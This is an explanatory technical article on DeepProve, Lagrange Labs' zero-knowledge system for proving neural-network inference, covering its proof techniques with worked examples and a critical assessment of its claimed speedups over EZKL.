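# DeepProve: how Lagrange Labs' system for proving AI inference works, and how to judge its benchmark claims

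## What DeepProve does and what a zkML benchmark measures

DeepProve is software for proving that a neural network produced a particular output. Lagrange Labs, a New York company that builds cryptographic tools for AI and blockchains, launched it in March 2025. Running a model with DeepProve produces the usual output plus a proof, a block of data that another party can check without rerunning the model or seeing its weights (the numbers a network learns in training). Researchers call this field zero-knowledge machine learning, or zkML. "Zero-knowledge" means that the proof reveals nothing about the secret parts of a computation except that the stated result is correct.

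Such proofs are needed because a customer sends a question to a company's server and sees only the text that comes back. The company may have run the model it advertises, but it may also have run a smaller one, or the same one with its numbers rounded more coarsely. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists both substitutions as hard for a user to detect from outside. Someone other than the developer may also be responsible. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a routing service that swaps models to save money and an attacker who tampers with the reply. Outside testers also cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company later serves.

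Cryptographic proofs are one of several ways to verify AI inference. Special hardware can certify which program it ran, but the customer must then trust the chip's maker. Several providers can repeat the computation and settle disputes, which works as long as one of them is honest. Statistical fingerprints of a model's internal values take little computation but give only statistical assurance. Xia and colleagues prefer proofs because anyone can check them without trusting a chip vendor. Proofs require a great deal of extra computation from whoever runs the model, which is why speed claims matter so much in this field.

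### What a proof establishes

The prover is the party that runs the model and makes the proof; the verifier is the party that checks it. Before any questions arrive, the prover publishes a commitment, a short value calculated from the weights that fixes them without showing them. Write *W* for the weights, *C* for the commitment, *x* for the input, *y* for the output and *F* for the network's architecture, meaning its arrangement of layers. A valid proof then establishes that the prover knows some *W* for which both of these hold:

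*y* = *F*(*x*, *W*) and *C* = Com(*W*)

Fiore (2024), in slides for a talk, relates this statement to what a customer wants. To cheat, a prover would need either a false proof that passes the check or a second set of weights with the same commitment. A sound proof system makes the false proof practically impossible, and a "binding" commitment does the same for the substitute weights. Customers who all hold the same *C* also know that the same model is used for all of them. The zero-knowledge property and a "hiding" commitment, from which nobody can work back to the weights, together keep the owner's weights private. The prover must still reveal the architecture, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) counts as a notable limitation of zkML.

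The formula does not cover whether *y* is true, how the model was trained, or whether it is safe to use. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a proof will confirm only that this model produced "Sydney" when given this question. Similarly, a deceptive model that is run faithfully yields a valid proof. Yet Lagrange's product documentation, *DeepProve*, markets the software as a way to "Prevent harmful or deceptive AI behavior". Proofs are useful for safety in a narrower way. If an auditor has examined the weights behind *C*, later proofs show that the company is still running those weights.

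The proof also doesn't show that the weights committed to in *C* are those of "Gemma 3" or "our premium model". If a model's weights are published, a system can let anyone recompute the commitment and compare it with *C*. If they are secret, the customer needs an auditor to confirm the match or has to take the company's word for it.

The guarantee depends on the software as well as the mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proving language-model replies, with machine-checked proofs of its protocol. But its developers decline to promise that their paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

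### Why the model has to become integers

Neural networks normally run on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of decimals. Proofs about them are awkward because the result of a long sum can change slightly with the order of the additions or the way the server groups its requests. Proof systems instead use a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by *p*. If *p* is 17, then 9 + 12 gives 4, and 5 × 7 gives 1. Nothing is rounded, so everyone who does the same calculation gets the same answer.

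With *p* = 17, the totals 20 and 3 have the same remainder, so a prover could pass one off as the other unless the system prevents it. Real systems use far larger primes, from about 31 bits to about 256 bits, but their totals are also far larger. In *Sable*, a paper on another prover for language models, Solberg (2026) calculates that adding 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can give a value near 2²⁹, which is close to that system's prime of roughly 2³¹. The designer must show that no value ever wraps around. A 256-bit field leaves ample room, but its arithmetic is slower because each multiplication takes several ordinary machine multiplications.

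Turning the model's decimals into integers is called quantization. If all the weights in a layer lie between −1 and 1 and each must fit into 8 bits, one way to do this is to multiply each weight by 127 and round. A weight of 0.3141 becomes 39.89, which rounds to 40 and converts back to 0.3150. The error is tiny, but similar errors across millions of weights pass through many layers and occasionally change the final answer.

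The proof covers only the integer model, not the floating-point original. In Solberg's system, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, picks the same most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text set. A customer with a valid proof from such a system knows exactly what ran, but still has to check how closely it matches the advertised model. Other schemes lose more or less accuracy, so the 86.3% figure doesn't measure DeepProve's accuracy.

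### From an exported model to a checked answer

Lagrange (2025), in its own account of the software, divides the work into three stages.

1. **Preprocessing** happens once per model. The developer exports the trained network as an ONNX file, a common format for moving models between programs, and supplies some sample inputs. DeepProve reads the file as a graph whose nodes are operations such as a matrix multiplication. It uses the sample inputs to compute the quantized model; running samples is the usual way to find out how large the values inside a network get, and so how to scale them. It also generates two keys, which are data that the prover and verifier will need later.
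2. **Proving** happens for every answer. DeepProve runs the quantized model on the input and records what each node took in and gave out, a record called the execution trace. It makes a proof for each node, using sum-check and lookup arguments, and then combines these into a single proof for the whole run.
3. **Verification** needs the input, the output, the commitment to the model, the verification key and the proof. The verifier never handles the weights.

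Lagrange lists the input among the things the verifier uses in the last stage, but also says the check never reveals the input data. Both can be true only if the verifier already has the input or receives a commitment to it in place of the data. A hospital that wants to hide patient records from the verifier needs to know which arrangement it is getting. The README for zkonduit's *EZKL*, an older zkML tool, is clearer about this. It lists separate statements that a user can prove, one with private data and a public network, one with a private network and public data, and one with everything public.

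### EZKL and the Halo2 circuit

Lagrange used EZKL as the baseline for DeepProve's 2025 speedup claims. It was a natural choice, since *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* described EZKL in March 2025 as the most mature open-source library of its kind, though still an early beta and unfit for production. Like DeepProve, EZKL starts from an ONNX file and sample inputs. It then translates the network into a circuit for Halo2, a general-purpose proof system not designed specifically for neural networks.

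A Halo2 circuit is like a very large spreadsheet. The prover fills the cells with the numbers from the computation. Fixed rules constrain how the cells in a row relate, and other rules require a result in one row to reappear unchanged wherever a later row uses it. For example, suppose an artificial neuron computes 3*a* + 2*b* and replaces any negative result with zero (ReLU). For *a* = 4 and *b* = 5, one row would hold 3 × 4 = 12, another 2 × 5 = 10, and another 12 + 10 = 22. A last row would hold the pair (22, 22), which must appear in a fixed table of valid ReLU inputs and outputs. Halo2 encodes the columns as polynomials, which lets the verifier check all the rules at once without reading the spreadsheet.

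Halo2 circuits for neural networks can get very large. A layer with 2,000 inputs and 100 outputs has 200,000 weights, and *Bionetta* (2025) estimates that the matching Halo2 circuit needs roughly 200,000 gates, or elementary operations. *Bionetta* is a technical report from Rarimo and Distributed Lab, software developers behind a competing tool, and clever layouts can fit several operations into one row of a circuit, so the figure is best treated as a guide to how circuits grow. DeepProve uses a protocol suited to matrix multiplication instead of writing out such a circuit. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes EZKL, which compiles a model's graph into a circuit, from DeepProve, which specialises in the structure of the models themselves.

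### The costs a benchmark should report

"Faster" can refer to several different things in zkML, and designers can often improve one by giving up another. Describing a single system therefore takes many numbers. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to set up, once per model, and then proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Pogorelec also reports that verifying a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, that the proof is 18.78 MB, and that the prover needs about 290 GB of main memory in addition to the graphics card's own. Solberg cites FlashProve's own test of accuracy after quantization, in which the integer model's top-ranked next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

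An invented example shows how a ranking can turn over. Systems A and B prove the same image classifier on the same machine.

| Cost | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Setup time, once per model | 60 minutes | 1 minute |
| Proving time, per answer | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Verification time, per answer | 0.5 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| Proof size | 4 MB | 8 kB |
| Memory while proving | 100 GB | 16 GB |
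| Answers that match the original model | 95% | 99% |

The makers of A can truthfully advertise proofs six times faster. But for *n* answers A needs 3,600 + 10*n* seconds in total and B needs 60 + 60*n*, so A takes less time only from the 71st answer. If only total time matters, a customer who wants 20 proofs should choose B, and one who wants 10,000 should choose A. Proof size, hardware and accuracy may also matter a good deal. A program on the Ethereum blockchain pays for every byte it handles, and *Bionetta* treats proofs under about 10 kB as reasonable there. A's proofs are too large for that use, however quickly A produces them. A also cannot run on an ordinary laptop, and its answers differ from the original model's five times as often as B's do.

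*Bionetta* compared DeepProve with EZKL in 2025 and confirmed that DeepProve generated proofs faster. It also found that DeepProve's proofs were several megabytes even for small networks, too large for use on a blockchain, and that its outputs contained a significant error. The report promotes a rival product designed for small proofs, so its choice of test suits that product, but a buyer who also needs small proofs would care about the same numbers.

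Timings also depend on which steps they include. "Proving time" might or might not include running the model and recording the trace, and verification time might leave out loading the key. A speedup means little unless the timings for both systems cover the same steps and use the same model and hardware.

### Releases, public code and licence

DeepProve has changed a lot since its launch, so benchmark results need dates. By 13 March 2025, Inference Labs (2025), another company in the field, had announced a partnership to use it. The early speed claims were for small networks: a convolutional neural network (CNN, a type common in image recognition) with 264,000 parameters and a plain dense network with 4 million.

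Lagrange dates its first proof of a full language model to August 2025. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. The first runs covered 10 tokens, and Lagrange's *Engineering updates* records a later increase to 1,024 tokens on the same hardware. On 29 September 2025 the company announced a proof for Gemma 3, a newer model from Google, and reported totals of more than 11 million proofs generated and 3 million inferences verified. The June 2026 press release, Lagrange Labs (2026), gives more than 12 million proofs and the same 3 million inferences. Most of the proofs were therefore generated no later than about two months after the first GPT-2 proof, so the total doesn't measure how well the later language-model code performs.

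The research paper *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) appeared in a public archive of cryptography papers on 30 May 2026. Six of its ten authors list Lagrange as an affiliation. The archive lists the paper for CCS 2026, a leading computer security conference, so the work has been through peer review. The full code followed on 3 June 2026, with the prover, the verifier and benchmarks for GPT-2 and Gemma 3. In a post that day, *DeepProve is open source*, nikkolasg (2026) mentioned that Llama 2 also runs "but not optimized".

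Code was public before then, and outsiders such as *Bionetta*'s developers tested it, but it was a different product. SourcePulse's *deep-prove by Lagrange-Labs*, an automated summary of the earlier README, lists support only for CNNs and multilayer perceptrons (networks of plain dense layers). SourceForge (2026), which registered a mirror of the project on 18 March 2026, lists the same two types. Contribution records in Exceeds AI's *Nicholas Mainardi* show that a Lagrange engineer was adding parts for transformers, the design behind language models, by July 2025. Some of that code was therefore in the repository well before the release, though the README did not yet list it. An outside test from 2025 is evidence about how DeepProve handled small networks at that time, and cannot confirm or refute the 2026 language-model figures.

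It is unclear what DeepProve's licence permits, even though the project is described as open source. The README of the June 2026 version, Lagrange Labs' *DeepProve*, names the company's own "Lagrange License" but doesn't give its terms. According to SourcePulse, that licence covered the core proving library in the earlier version, and the rest was under Apache 2.0 and MIT, two standard licences that allow commercial use. SourcePulse warns that the custom licence may restrict commercial use and recommends asking about it. SourceForge lists the whole project as Apache 2.0, but this looks like a mistake because it conflicts with the README. A company planning to build on DeepProve should read the licence file before relying on either listing.

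Lagrange also earns money from proofs. Clients pay fees to its Prover Network, a marketplace of machines that generate proofs on demand, and Lagrange says the network pays the machines' operators in the company's own LA token. Impressive benchmark figures help sell both the proofs and the token, which is a good reason to check the figures but doesn't show that they are wrong.

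## How DeepProve proves a neural network's computation

DeepProve checks a network from its output back to its input. At each layer, it reduces a claim about a long list of numbers to a claim about a single number, then passes that claim to the layer before it. DeepProve uses the sum-check protocol for linear layers, whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs, and lookup arguments for operations such as ReLU and softmax.

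### Checking a matrix multiplication

Suppose a layer's weight matrix *W* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and its input is *x* = (5, 6). The output is *y* = (17, 39), because 1·5 + 2·6 = 17 and 3·5 + 4·6 = 39. The arithmetic below is modulo 101.

The verifier could redo these four multiplications, but a real layer has millions and its weights may be secret. Instead, both parties treat each list of numbers as a polynomial. The output becomes *y*(*r*) = 17(1 − *r*) + 39*r*, which equals 17 at *r* = 0 and 39 at *r* = 1. Similarly, *x*(*c*) = 5 + *c*. The matrix needs one variable for the row and one for the column, so it becomes *W*(*r*, *c*) = 1 + 2*r* + *c*.

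These polynomials are multilinear extensions. "Multilinear" means that no variable has a power above one, and "extension" means that the polynomial also has values at points such as *r* = 3, where the original list has no entry. A table with 2ⁿ entries, each labelled by *n* bits, has exactly one:

*f*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) = Σ_b *f*(*b*) · ∏ᵢ [*b*ᵢ*r*ᵢ + (1 − *b*ᵢ)(1 − *r*ᵢ)]

The sum runs over all labels *b*. Changing even one entry of the table changes the polynomial's value at almost every point, so a check at one random point can catch an error anywhere in the table. ChainSafe's *Understanding GKR* describes this spreading of errors as the first building block of such proofs.

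The check then goes as follows.

1. The verifier picks a random row challenge, say 3, and computes *y*(3) = 83 from the claimed output. If the output is correct, 83 must equal *W*(3, 0)·*x*(0) + *W*(3, 1)·*x*(1).
2. The prover sends the polynomial *g*(*t*) = *W*(3, *t*)·*x*(*t*) = (7 + *t*)(5 + *t*), multiplied out as *t*² + 12*t* + 35. The verifier confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 35 + 48 = 83.
3. The verifier picks a second challenge, say 4, and computes *g*(4) = 99. The prover replies that *W*(3, 4) = 11 and *x*(4) = 9, whose product is indeed 99. Only those two values remain to be checked.

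Suppose the prover claims the false output (17, 40). Then *y*(3) = 86, and the honest *g* fails because it adds up to 83. The prover could instead send *t*² + 15*t* + 35, which does add up to 86. But at *t* = 4 this gives 111, or 10 modulo 101, while the true product is 99. The prover then has to lie about *W*(3, 4) or *x*(4) as well, and a later step checks both. This false polynomial would go undetected only if the second challenge were 0. Another false polynomial could match the true one at two points at most, because both have degree two.

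The prover must not know the challenges in advance. If it knew that the challenge would be 3, it could submit the false output (20, 41), which also gives 83 and would pass every later step. Non-interactive systems prevent this by computing each challenge from a hash of everything the prover has sent so far, a method known as Fiat–Shamir.

For a layer with 2ᵃ outputs and 2ᵇ inputs, the statement to check is

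*y*(*r*) = Σ_j *W*(*r*, *j*) · *x*(*j*), with *j* running over all strings of *b* bits.

Sum-check takes one round for each of the *b* bits, and each round halves the number of terms left. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has over a million multiplications, but the prover sends ten polynomials, each described by three numbers. A false output passes the check with probability at most (*a* + 2*b*)/*p*, where *p* is the prime. This bound is 3/101 for the toy layer and 30/*p* for the large one, which is negligible if *p* has 254 bits. Systems with 31-bit primes have to draw their challenges from a larger field.

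The prover still has to run the model. The extra work of proving grows with the number of entries in the matrices, which can be far smaller than the number of multiplications when the layer processes many tokens at once. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, found a result consistent with this on a modified copy of DeepProve. When they doubled the context for TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, from 8 tokens to 16, proving time rose only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds, because the weights accounted for most of that time.

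The README for Gailly and colleagues' code makes a stronger claim, "sublinear proving time in model size". Taken literally, this can't be right for large models, since the prover has to use every weight at least once. Proving time may still look sublinear in small tests because of fixed overhead. In Lim and Yong's tests on synthetic blocks, proving time grew more slowly than block width, but the rate varied so much that they declined to extrapolate.

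### Passing the claim back through the network

Two claims remained in the example. The first, *W*(3, 4) = 11, is about the secret weights. The prover settles it by "opening" the commitment, which means proving that the committed polynomial equals 11 at that point without sending the polynomial.

The second claim is *x*(4) = 9. If *x* is the network's input and the verifier has it, the verifier checks the claim by computing 5 + 4. Otherwise *x* is the output of an earlier layer, and *x*(4) = 9 becomes the starting claim for that layer, just as *y*(3) = 83 was for this one. The process repeats until the only claims left are about the input and the committed weights. This is the idea of GKR, the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. If two later layers use the same output, the verifier has two claims about it, and a random combination can merge them into one.

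A Halo2 circuit for the same layer would roughly need cells for the products 5, 12, 15 and 24, and the prover would commit to the columns that hold them. With sum-check, the prover never commits to those products. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a competing system, notes that Halo2 does not naturally exploit the structure of matrix multiplication, so EZKL's prover has to handle a largely dense set of constraints. DeepProve's prover still has to commit to some intermediate values for each answer. In one TinyLlama run, Lim and Yong attributed 8.8% of proving time to these commitments and 40.2% to the sum-check reductions.

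Benno and colleagues also criticise DeepProve for relying on GKR, which they describe as a general-purpose tool that adds at least a constant factor to the work of matrix multiplication. ChainSafe, citing a 2013 source, puts the slowdown at less than tenfold. The overhead arises when a prover treats a matrix product as a circuit of separate additions and multiplications. The worked example avoids it by treating the whole product as a single sum, and Lagrange's description of its linear layers suggests that DeepProve does the same. This seems to weaken the criticism for matrix products.

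Passing claims backwards is sequential, which would be awkward for a large model. DeepProve can cut the network into chunks and commit to the values at each cut. Separate machines can then prove their chunks at the same time, and each needs less memory.

### ReLU, rescaling and softmax

No low-degree polynomial matches ReLU over a large range of inputs, so DeepProve, like EZKL, looks up each pair of input and output in a fixed table. Suppose a layer applies ReLU to (2, −1, 2) and gets (2, 0, 2), and the table has five rows:

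| Input | Output | Input + 10 × output, modulo 101 | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 22 | 2 |

The 10 in the third column is a random challenge that folds each pair into one number. The layer's three pairs become 22, 100 and 22. Write *a*ᵢ for these looked-up values, *t*ⱼ for the table's values and *m*ⱼ for the number of times the prover used each row. If every *a*ᵢ is in the table, then

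Σᵢ 1/(α + *a*ᵢ) = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ/(α + *t*ⱼ)

for any challenge α that leaves no denominator at zero. Each sum is the derivative of the logarithm of a product, (α + *a*₁)(α + *a*₂)… on the left, which is why cryptographers call the method "logup".

When α = 3, the terms modulo 101 are 1/25, which is 97 (because 25 × 97 leaves remainder 1), and 1/2, which is 51. The left side is 97 + 51 + 97, which reduces to 43, and the right side is 51 + 2 × 97, also 43. If the prover instead claims that ReLU(−1) = 1, that pair folds to 9, its term is 1/12, or 59, and the left side becomes 51. No row of the table has a matching term. Whatever counts the prover fixed beforehand, the two sides can agree for at most seven values of α, or in general *N* + *M* − 1 for *N* lookups in a table of *M* rows. The number of lookups must also stay below *p*, or enough copies of one false value could cancel out.

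To add up the fractions, the prover keeps numerators and denominators separate and combines them in pairs:

*n*₁/*d*₁ + *n*₂/*d*₂ = (*n*₁*d*₂ + *n*₂*d*₁)/(*d*₁*d*₂)

This forms a tree of additions and multiplications, which GKR can check layer by layer without commitments to the partial sums. The README's term for the combination is "logup GKR".

Rescaling is necessary because multiplying quantized numbers makes them larger. To divide 83 by 16, a prover can supply the quotient 5 and the remainder 3. The verifier checks that 83 = 16·5 + 3, and lookups confirm that both numbers are in their allowed ranges. Without the range check, a quotient of 4 and a remainder of 19 would also pass. Softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to one, requires exponentials and a division. A lookup table can supply the exponentials, and a similar check can handle the division.

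According to Benno and colleagues, EZKL can only build tables for small ranges of values. A full table for 24-bit inputs has nearly 17 million rows, so any system has to split or otherwise limit its tables.

### Proving a finished answer

A language model generates one token at a time, adding each to the text before generating the next. For a 100-token prompt and a 50-token answer, proving each step from scratch would mean processing 100 + 101 + … + 149 = 6,225 token positions. Servers avoid this repetition by storing earlier results in memory, but then a proof has to show that every read from memory returned the right value. Gailly and colleagues reject both options because they require too much computation.

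After the answer is finished, DeepProve runs the model once over the prompt and answer together, which takes 149 positions in the example. One run is enough because the causal mask lets each position use only itself and earlier tokens, so the scores at position 100 are the same whether or not the later tokens are present. If the scores at position 100 select token 101, those at 101 select token 102, and so on to the end, the answer is the same one that step-by-step generation would have produced.

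The equivalence requires integer arithmetic that doesn't depend on later tokens. DeepProve sets its quantization scales in advance from sample inputs. If it computed them from each full text, a later token could change an earlier result. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same causal-mask argument to prove whole transcripts of AI agents, and its quantization scheme doesn't depend on the input either.

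According to the README, the proof runs from token embeddings to "next-token argmax", the choice of the token with the highest score. The README mentions no other way of choosing a token. A prover can use range lookups to show that no other token's score exceeds the chosen one's. Lim and Yong tested this check on GPT-2. When they changed one output token after proving, the argmax constraint failed and the verifier rejected the answer.

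The public evidence therefore supports only the claim that DeepProve can prove greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the top-scoring token. Many chat services choose randomly among likely tokens, and a proof of that would also have to cover the source of randomness. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) does this by committing to the sampling rule and its key. It also points out that a normal floating-point server sometimes picks a different token from the quantized integer version of the model, and an honest provider then cannot produce a proof. A company using DeepProve would be safest generating its answers with the quantized model.

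### Attention, normalization and rotary embeddings

Attention compares tokens by multiplying a matrix of "queries" by a matrix of "keys", then uses the softmax of the results to average a matrix of "values". The sum-check formula applies to these products, but both factors come from earlier layers, so the prover must carry both remaining claims back through the network. Gemma 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several sets of queries share keys and values. For that model, Lagrange introduced an "Einsum" layer, named after a notation for sums of products, which can express many such multiplications in one form.

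In the single pass over the text, the model still compares every token with all earlier tokens. In Lim and Yong's GPT-2 tests, the attention part of a layer took 3.35 seconds to prove at 16 tokens and 10.05 seconds at 256. The feed-forward part, which handles each token separately, went from 3.94 to 7.79 seconds over the same range. Attention therefore becomes the slower part to prove as texts get longer.

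Rotary embeddings, which Gemma 3 uses to encode word order, rotate pairs of numbers by an angle that depends on the token's position. A pair (*u*, *v*) becomes (*u* cos θ − *v* sin θ, *u* sin θ + *v* cos θ). The sines and cosines are fixed in advance, so each new number is another weighted sum.

Normalization is less exact. It divides a list of numbers by a measure of their typical size, which involves a square root. In the code that Lim and Yong examined, the verifier accepts a result if its overall size is within a set error bound. They had not proved that every result inside the bound leads to the same output tokens, so a dishonest prover may have a little freedom to choose between tokens with nearly equal scores. Nobody has shown an attack that uses this freedom, but DeepProve proves a slightly looser statement than "this integer model produced exactly this output".

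### What DeepProve inherited, and the gap in its public code

DeepProve reuses the sum-check and GKR code of Ceno, a system from the blockchain company Scroll for proving that ordinary programs ran correctly. DeepProve's approach to neural networks resembles that of zkCNN, a 2021 system that applied sum-check and GKR layer by layer to convolutional networks. Tianyi Liu and Yupeng Zhang worked on both the zkCNN and DeepProve papers, though DeepProve's README credits only Ceno for code.

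The newer part of DeepProve is its proof of complete language-model answers. Gailly and colleagues contrast this with zkGPT, which they call a partial proof of concept for a single token. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents its system as a proof of GPT-2 inference without distinguishing between a single token and a complete answer. DeepProve's claim to be the first system for full inference is harder to settle. The zkAgent paper appeared in the same public archive as DeepProve's almost four months earlier, in February 2026, but Lagrange had announced its GPT-2 proof in August 2025.

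In February 2026, Benno and colleagues wrote that DeepProve's latest public code lacked certain lookup arguments. They meant proofs that an operation such as Gather, which picks entries from a list by their index, had read the right entries. These are separate from the lookup tables for ReLU. A language model performs this kind of operation in its first step, when it uses a token's number to fetch a row of the embedding matrix. Without a check, a dishonest prover could fetch the wrong row.

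The June 2026 release appears to close this gap for language models, since its README lists token embeddings as part of the proof. Lim and Yong's version represents each token as a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 at the token's number and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix selects the right row, so ordinary sum-check can prove that the row was read correctly. Their copy includes their own changes to the lookup code, so it is good but not conclusive evidence about Lagrange's version. The README doesn't list general support for Gather, so anyone whose network uses it for something else should test that operation first.

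### The commitment scheme and the hiding step

DeepProve probably uses the HyperKZG commitment scheme over BN254, an elliptic curve whose arithmetic uses a 254-bit prime. Lim and Yong report this scheme for their copy and don't list it among the parts they changed. HyperKZG depends on public parameters made from a secret number, and anyone who knows that number can forge openings. In the example, such a person could "prove" that *W*(3, 4) is 12. Lim and Yong generated test parameters on their own machine, which is fine for measuring speed. A real service needs parameters from a ceremony in which many parties contribute randomness and at least one destroys its share.

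Sum-check does not hide the weights by itself. When the prover reveals that *W*(3, 4) = 11, the verifier learns that 6*w*₀₀ − 8*w*₀₁ − 9*w*₁₀ + 12*w*₁₁ = 11, where the *w*s are the four secret weights. Four independent equations like this would reveal the whole matrix. A zero-knowledge version has to mask these values and the messages sent during sum-check. Jolt Atlas does this by sending commitments in place of the values and mixing the proof with a random one. Benno and colleagues describe the overhead of this technique as small in Jolt, the system Jolt Atlas is based on.

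It is unclear whether DeepProve's published timings include such masking. The README calls the software a zero-knowledge proof system, but its benchmark table doesn't mention masking. Lim and Yong say that their prototype adds no masking and might leak information about the weights, which suggests that the DeepProve code they started from doesn't mask by default. This hardly matters for GPT-2 and Gemma 3, because their weights are public. A company with a secret model should ask Lagrange whether masking was on during the benchmarks and how much proving time it adds.

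## How to check the claimed speedups over EZKL

DeepProve launched in March 2025 with two claimed speedups over EZKL. SourcePulse's summary of the README from that period lists proving as 158 times faster for a CNN with 264,000 parameters and 54 times faster for a dense network with 4 million. By 27 May, Lagrange said DeepProve was "up to" 1000 times faster than "the baseline" at proving, 671 times faster at verification and 1150 times faster at one-time setup, but did not name the baseline or the models.

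The best source for the times behind the launch claims is a software engineer's blog post, Noda's *Verifiable On-Chain AI with zkML and Cryptographic Proofs*. It lists times in seconds for DeepProve and EZKL on both launch models. The account is secondhand, but its proving times fit the launch ratios.

| Claimed speedup | Model | EZKL | DeepProve | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving, 158x | CNN, 264,000 parameters | about 196 s | 1.24 s | SourcePulse; times from Noda |
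| Proving, 54x | Dense, 4 million parameters | 126.8 s | 2.3 s | SourcePulse; times from Noda |
| Verification, up to 521x | CNN, 264,000 parameters | over 5 minutes | 0.6 s | Noda |
| Proving, up to 1000x | Not named | Not given | Not given | Lagrange |
| Verification, up to 671x | Dense network, according to Noda | Not given | "under 0.5 seconds" | Lagrange; time from Lagrange's product documentation |
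| Setup, up to 1150x | Not named | Not given | Not given | Lagrange |

None of these sources specifies the processor, the EZKL version or its precision settings, so an outsider can't repeat the comparison exactly and has to test the ratios in other ways.

### Matching each ratio to its model

The 158x figure describes one small CNN, but in its September 2025 press release about Gemma 3, Lagrange wrote that the system "maintains DeepProve's 158x performance advantage over competing zkML solutions". The CNN result is no evidence of the speedup on Gemma 3, because even the smallest Gemma 3 model has about a thousand times as many parameters and a different architecture.

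Lagrange's product documentation describes the speedup as "up to" 1000x, but the documentation's welcome page gives "~1000x", which most readers will take to mean a typical result. A 1000x speedup on some model is possible. If DeepProve took 2.3 seconds, EZKL would have to take about 38 minutes, and it does take that long on some networks. But a buyer who doesn't know which model the figure comes from can't tell whether that model resembles their own.

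According to the same documentation, DeepProve's advantage grows with model size and complexity. The launch figures don't show this for size, since the dense network has 15 times as many parameters as the CNN but about a third of the speedup. This is less surprising given that a CNN applies each weight at many positions in an image, so it does far more work per parameter than a dense network. Compared with the dense network, the CNN took EZKL longer and DeepProve about half as long. To estimate the gain for a new model, it therefore helps to find a test on a model with a similar architecture, not just a similar parameter count.

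### Do the absolute times fit?

The proving times are consistent with the claimed speedups. Dividing 196 by 1.24 gives 158, and dividing 126.8 by 2.3 gives 55, which matches the claimed 54 after allowing for rounding.

The verification speedups are more doubtful. The 521x and 671x figures appear to compare DeepProve's verifier with EZKL's, since Noda's post gives times of 0.6 seconds for DeepProve and over five minutes for EZKL, a ratio of just over 500. Noda describes the figures as comparisons with running the model again. This can't be right, because a graphics processor would then need about five minutes to run a CNN with 264,000 parameters, a task that actually takes milliseconds.

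But five minutes is a very long time for EZKL to verify a proof. The 671x claim has the same problem. Combined with the documentation's "under 0.5 seconds", it allows an EZKL verification time of up to about 335 seconds. In *Bionetta*'s tests, EZKL verified a proof in 2.0 seconds for LeNet5, a small CNN, 5.4 seconds for a dense network with two million parameters, and 40.6 seconds for MobileNetV2, the slowest of the five models. Benno and colleagues cite a time of 0.34 seconds for nanoGPT, a small language model, from EZKL's own published benchmark.

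For 671x to hold against an EZKL time of 5.4 seconds, DeepProve would have to verify in 8 milliseconds. Lagrange would probably have advertised that figure instead of "under 0.5 seconds" if it had achieved it. It seems more likely that the EZKL timing included something besides the check itself. The nanoGPT benchmark lists 192 seconds for generating EZKL's verification key, so including a step like that would bring the total to minutes. This is a guess, since Lagrange doesn't explain in its post what the timing covered.

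zkCNN, a 2021 system with an approach similar to DeepProve's, gives a safer estimate of the speedup. *Bionetta* found that zkCNN verified 5 to 7 times faster than EZKL on the three models both tools could run. DeepProve may do somewhat better, but until Lagrange publishes the times behind its 671x figure, a buyer should plan for a gain of around ten times on small networks.

The setup claim is easier to believe, though it has no published times either. Generating EZKL's keys for nanoGPT took 404 seconds in total, while Benno and colleagues' own sum-check system needed about 0.5 seconds for the same model, a ratio of roughly 820. The times probably come from different machines, but they show that ratios of this size are normal when one system has very little setup to do.

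### Who else has measured it

*VeriLLM* (2025), a paper on a different way of verifying language models, credits DeepProve with proofs 54 to 158 times faster and groups it with GPU systems. The figures appear in a summary of related work and repeat Lagrange's launch claims, so they don't independently confirm the speedup.

The developers of Bionetta, a rival tool from Rarimo and Distributed Lab, published two rounds of tests that ran DeepProve and EZKL side by side. The first, *Benchmarking Bionetta, the client-side zkML framework*, used seven dense networks with ReLU on a six-core Intel laptop with 16 GB of memory. DeepProve had the shortest proving times of the five tools, including Bionetta.

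The post also compares Bionetta with EZKL, which gives a rough lower limit for DeepProve's speedup over EZKL. Bionetta was 421 times faster than EZKL on a network with large matrices and only ten ReLU operations, and 6.1 times faster on a network with many of both. If DeepProve beat Bionetta on both networks, as the post's summary implies, it was more than 421 times faster than EZKL on the first and more than 6.1 times faster on the second. This makes Lagrange's 54x figure for a dense network quite plausible, but the ratio could easily be much higher or lower on another dense network.

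The second round is in the *Bionetta* technical report, which used a server with a 16-thread Intel Xeon E5-2665 processor and 350 GB of memory. Bionetta's developers tested the latest public version of each tool, which for DeepProve was 2025 code, well before the full release of June 2026. The tests used dense networks with one hidden layer, in twelve sizes from about 0.4 million to 4.8 million parameters, and the results are shown in a chart. The report confirms that DeepProve generated proofs faster than EZKL but doesn't quantify the difference. Since the chart covers only dense networks, it can't confirm the 158x claim for a CNN.

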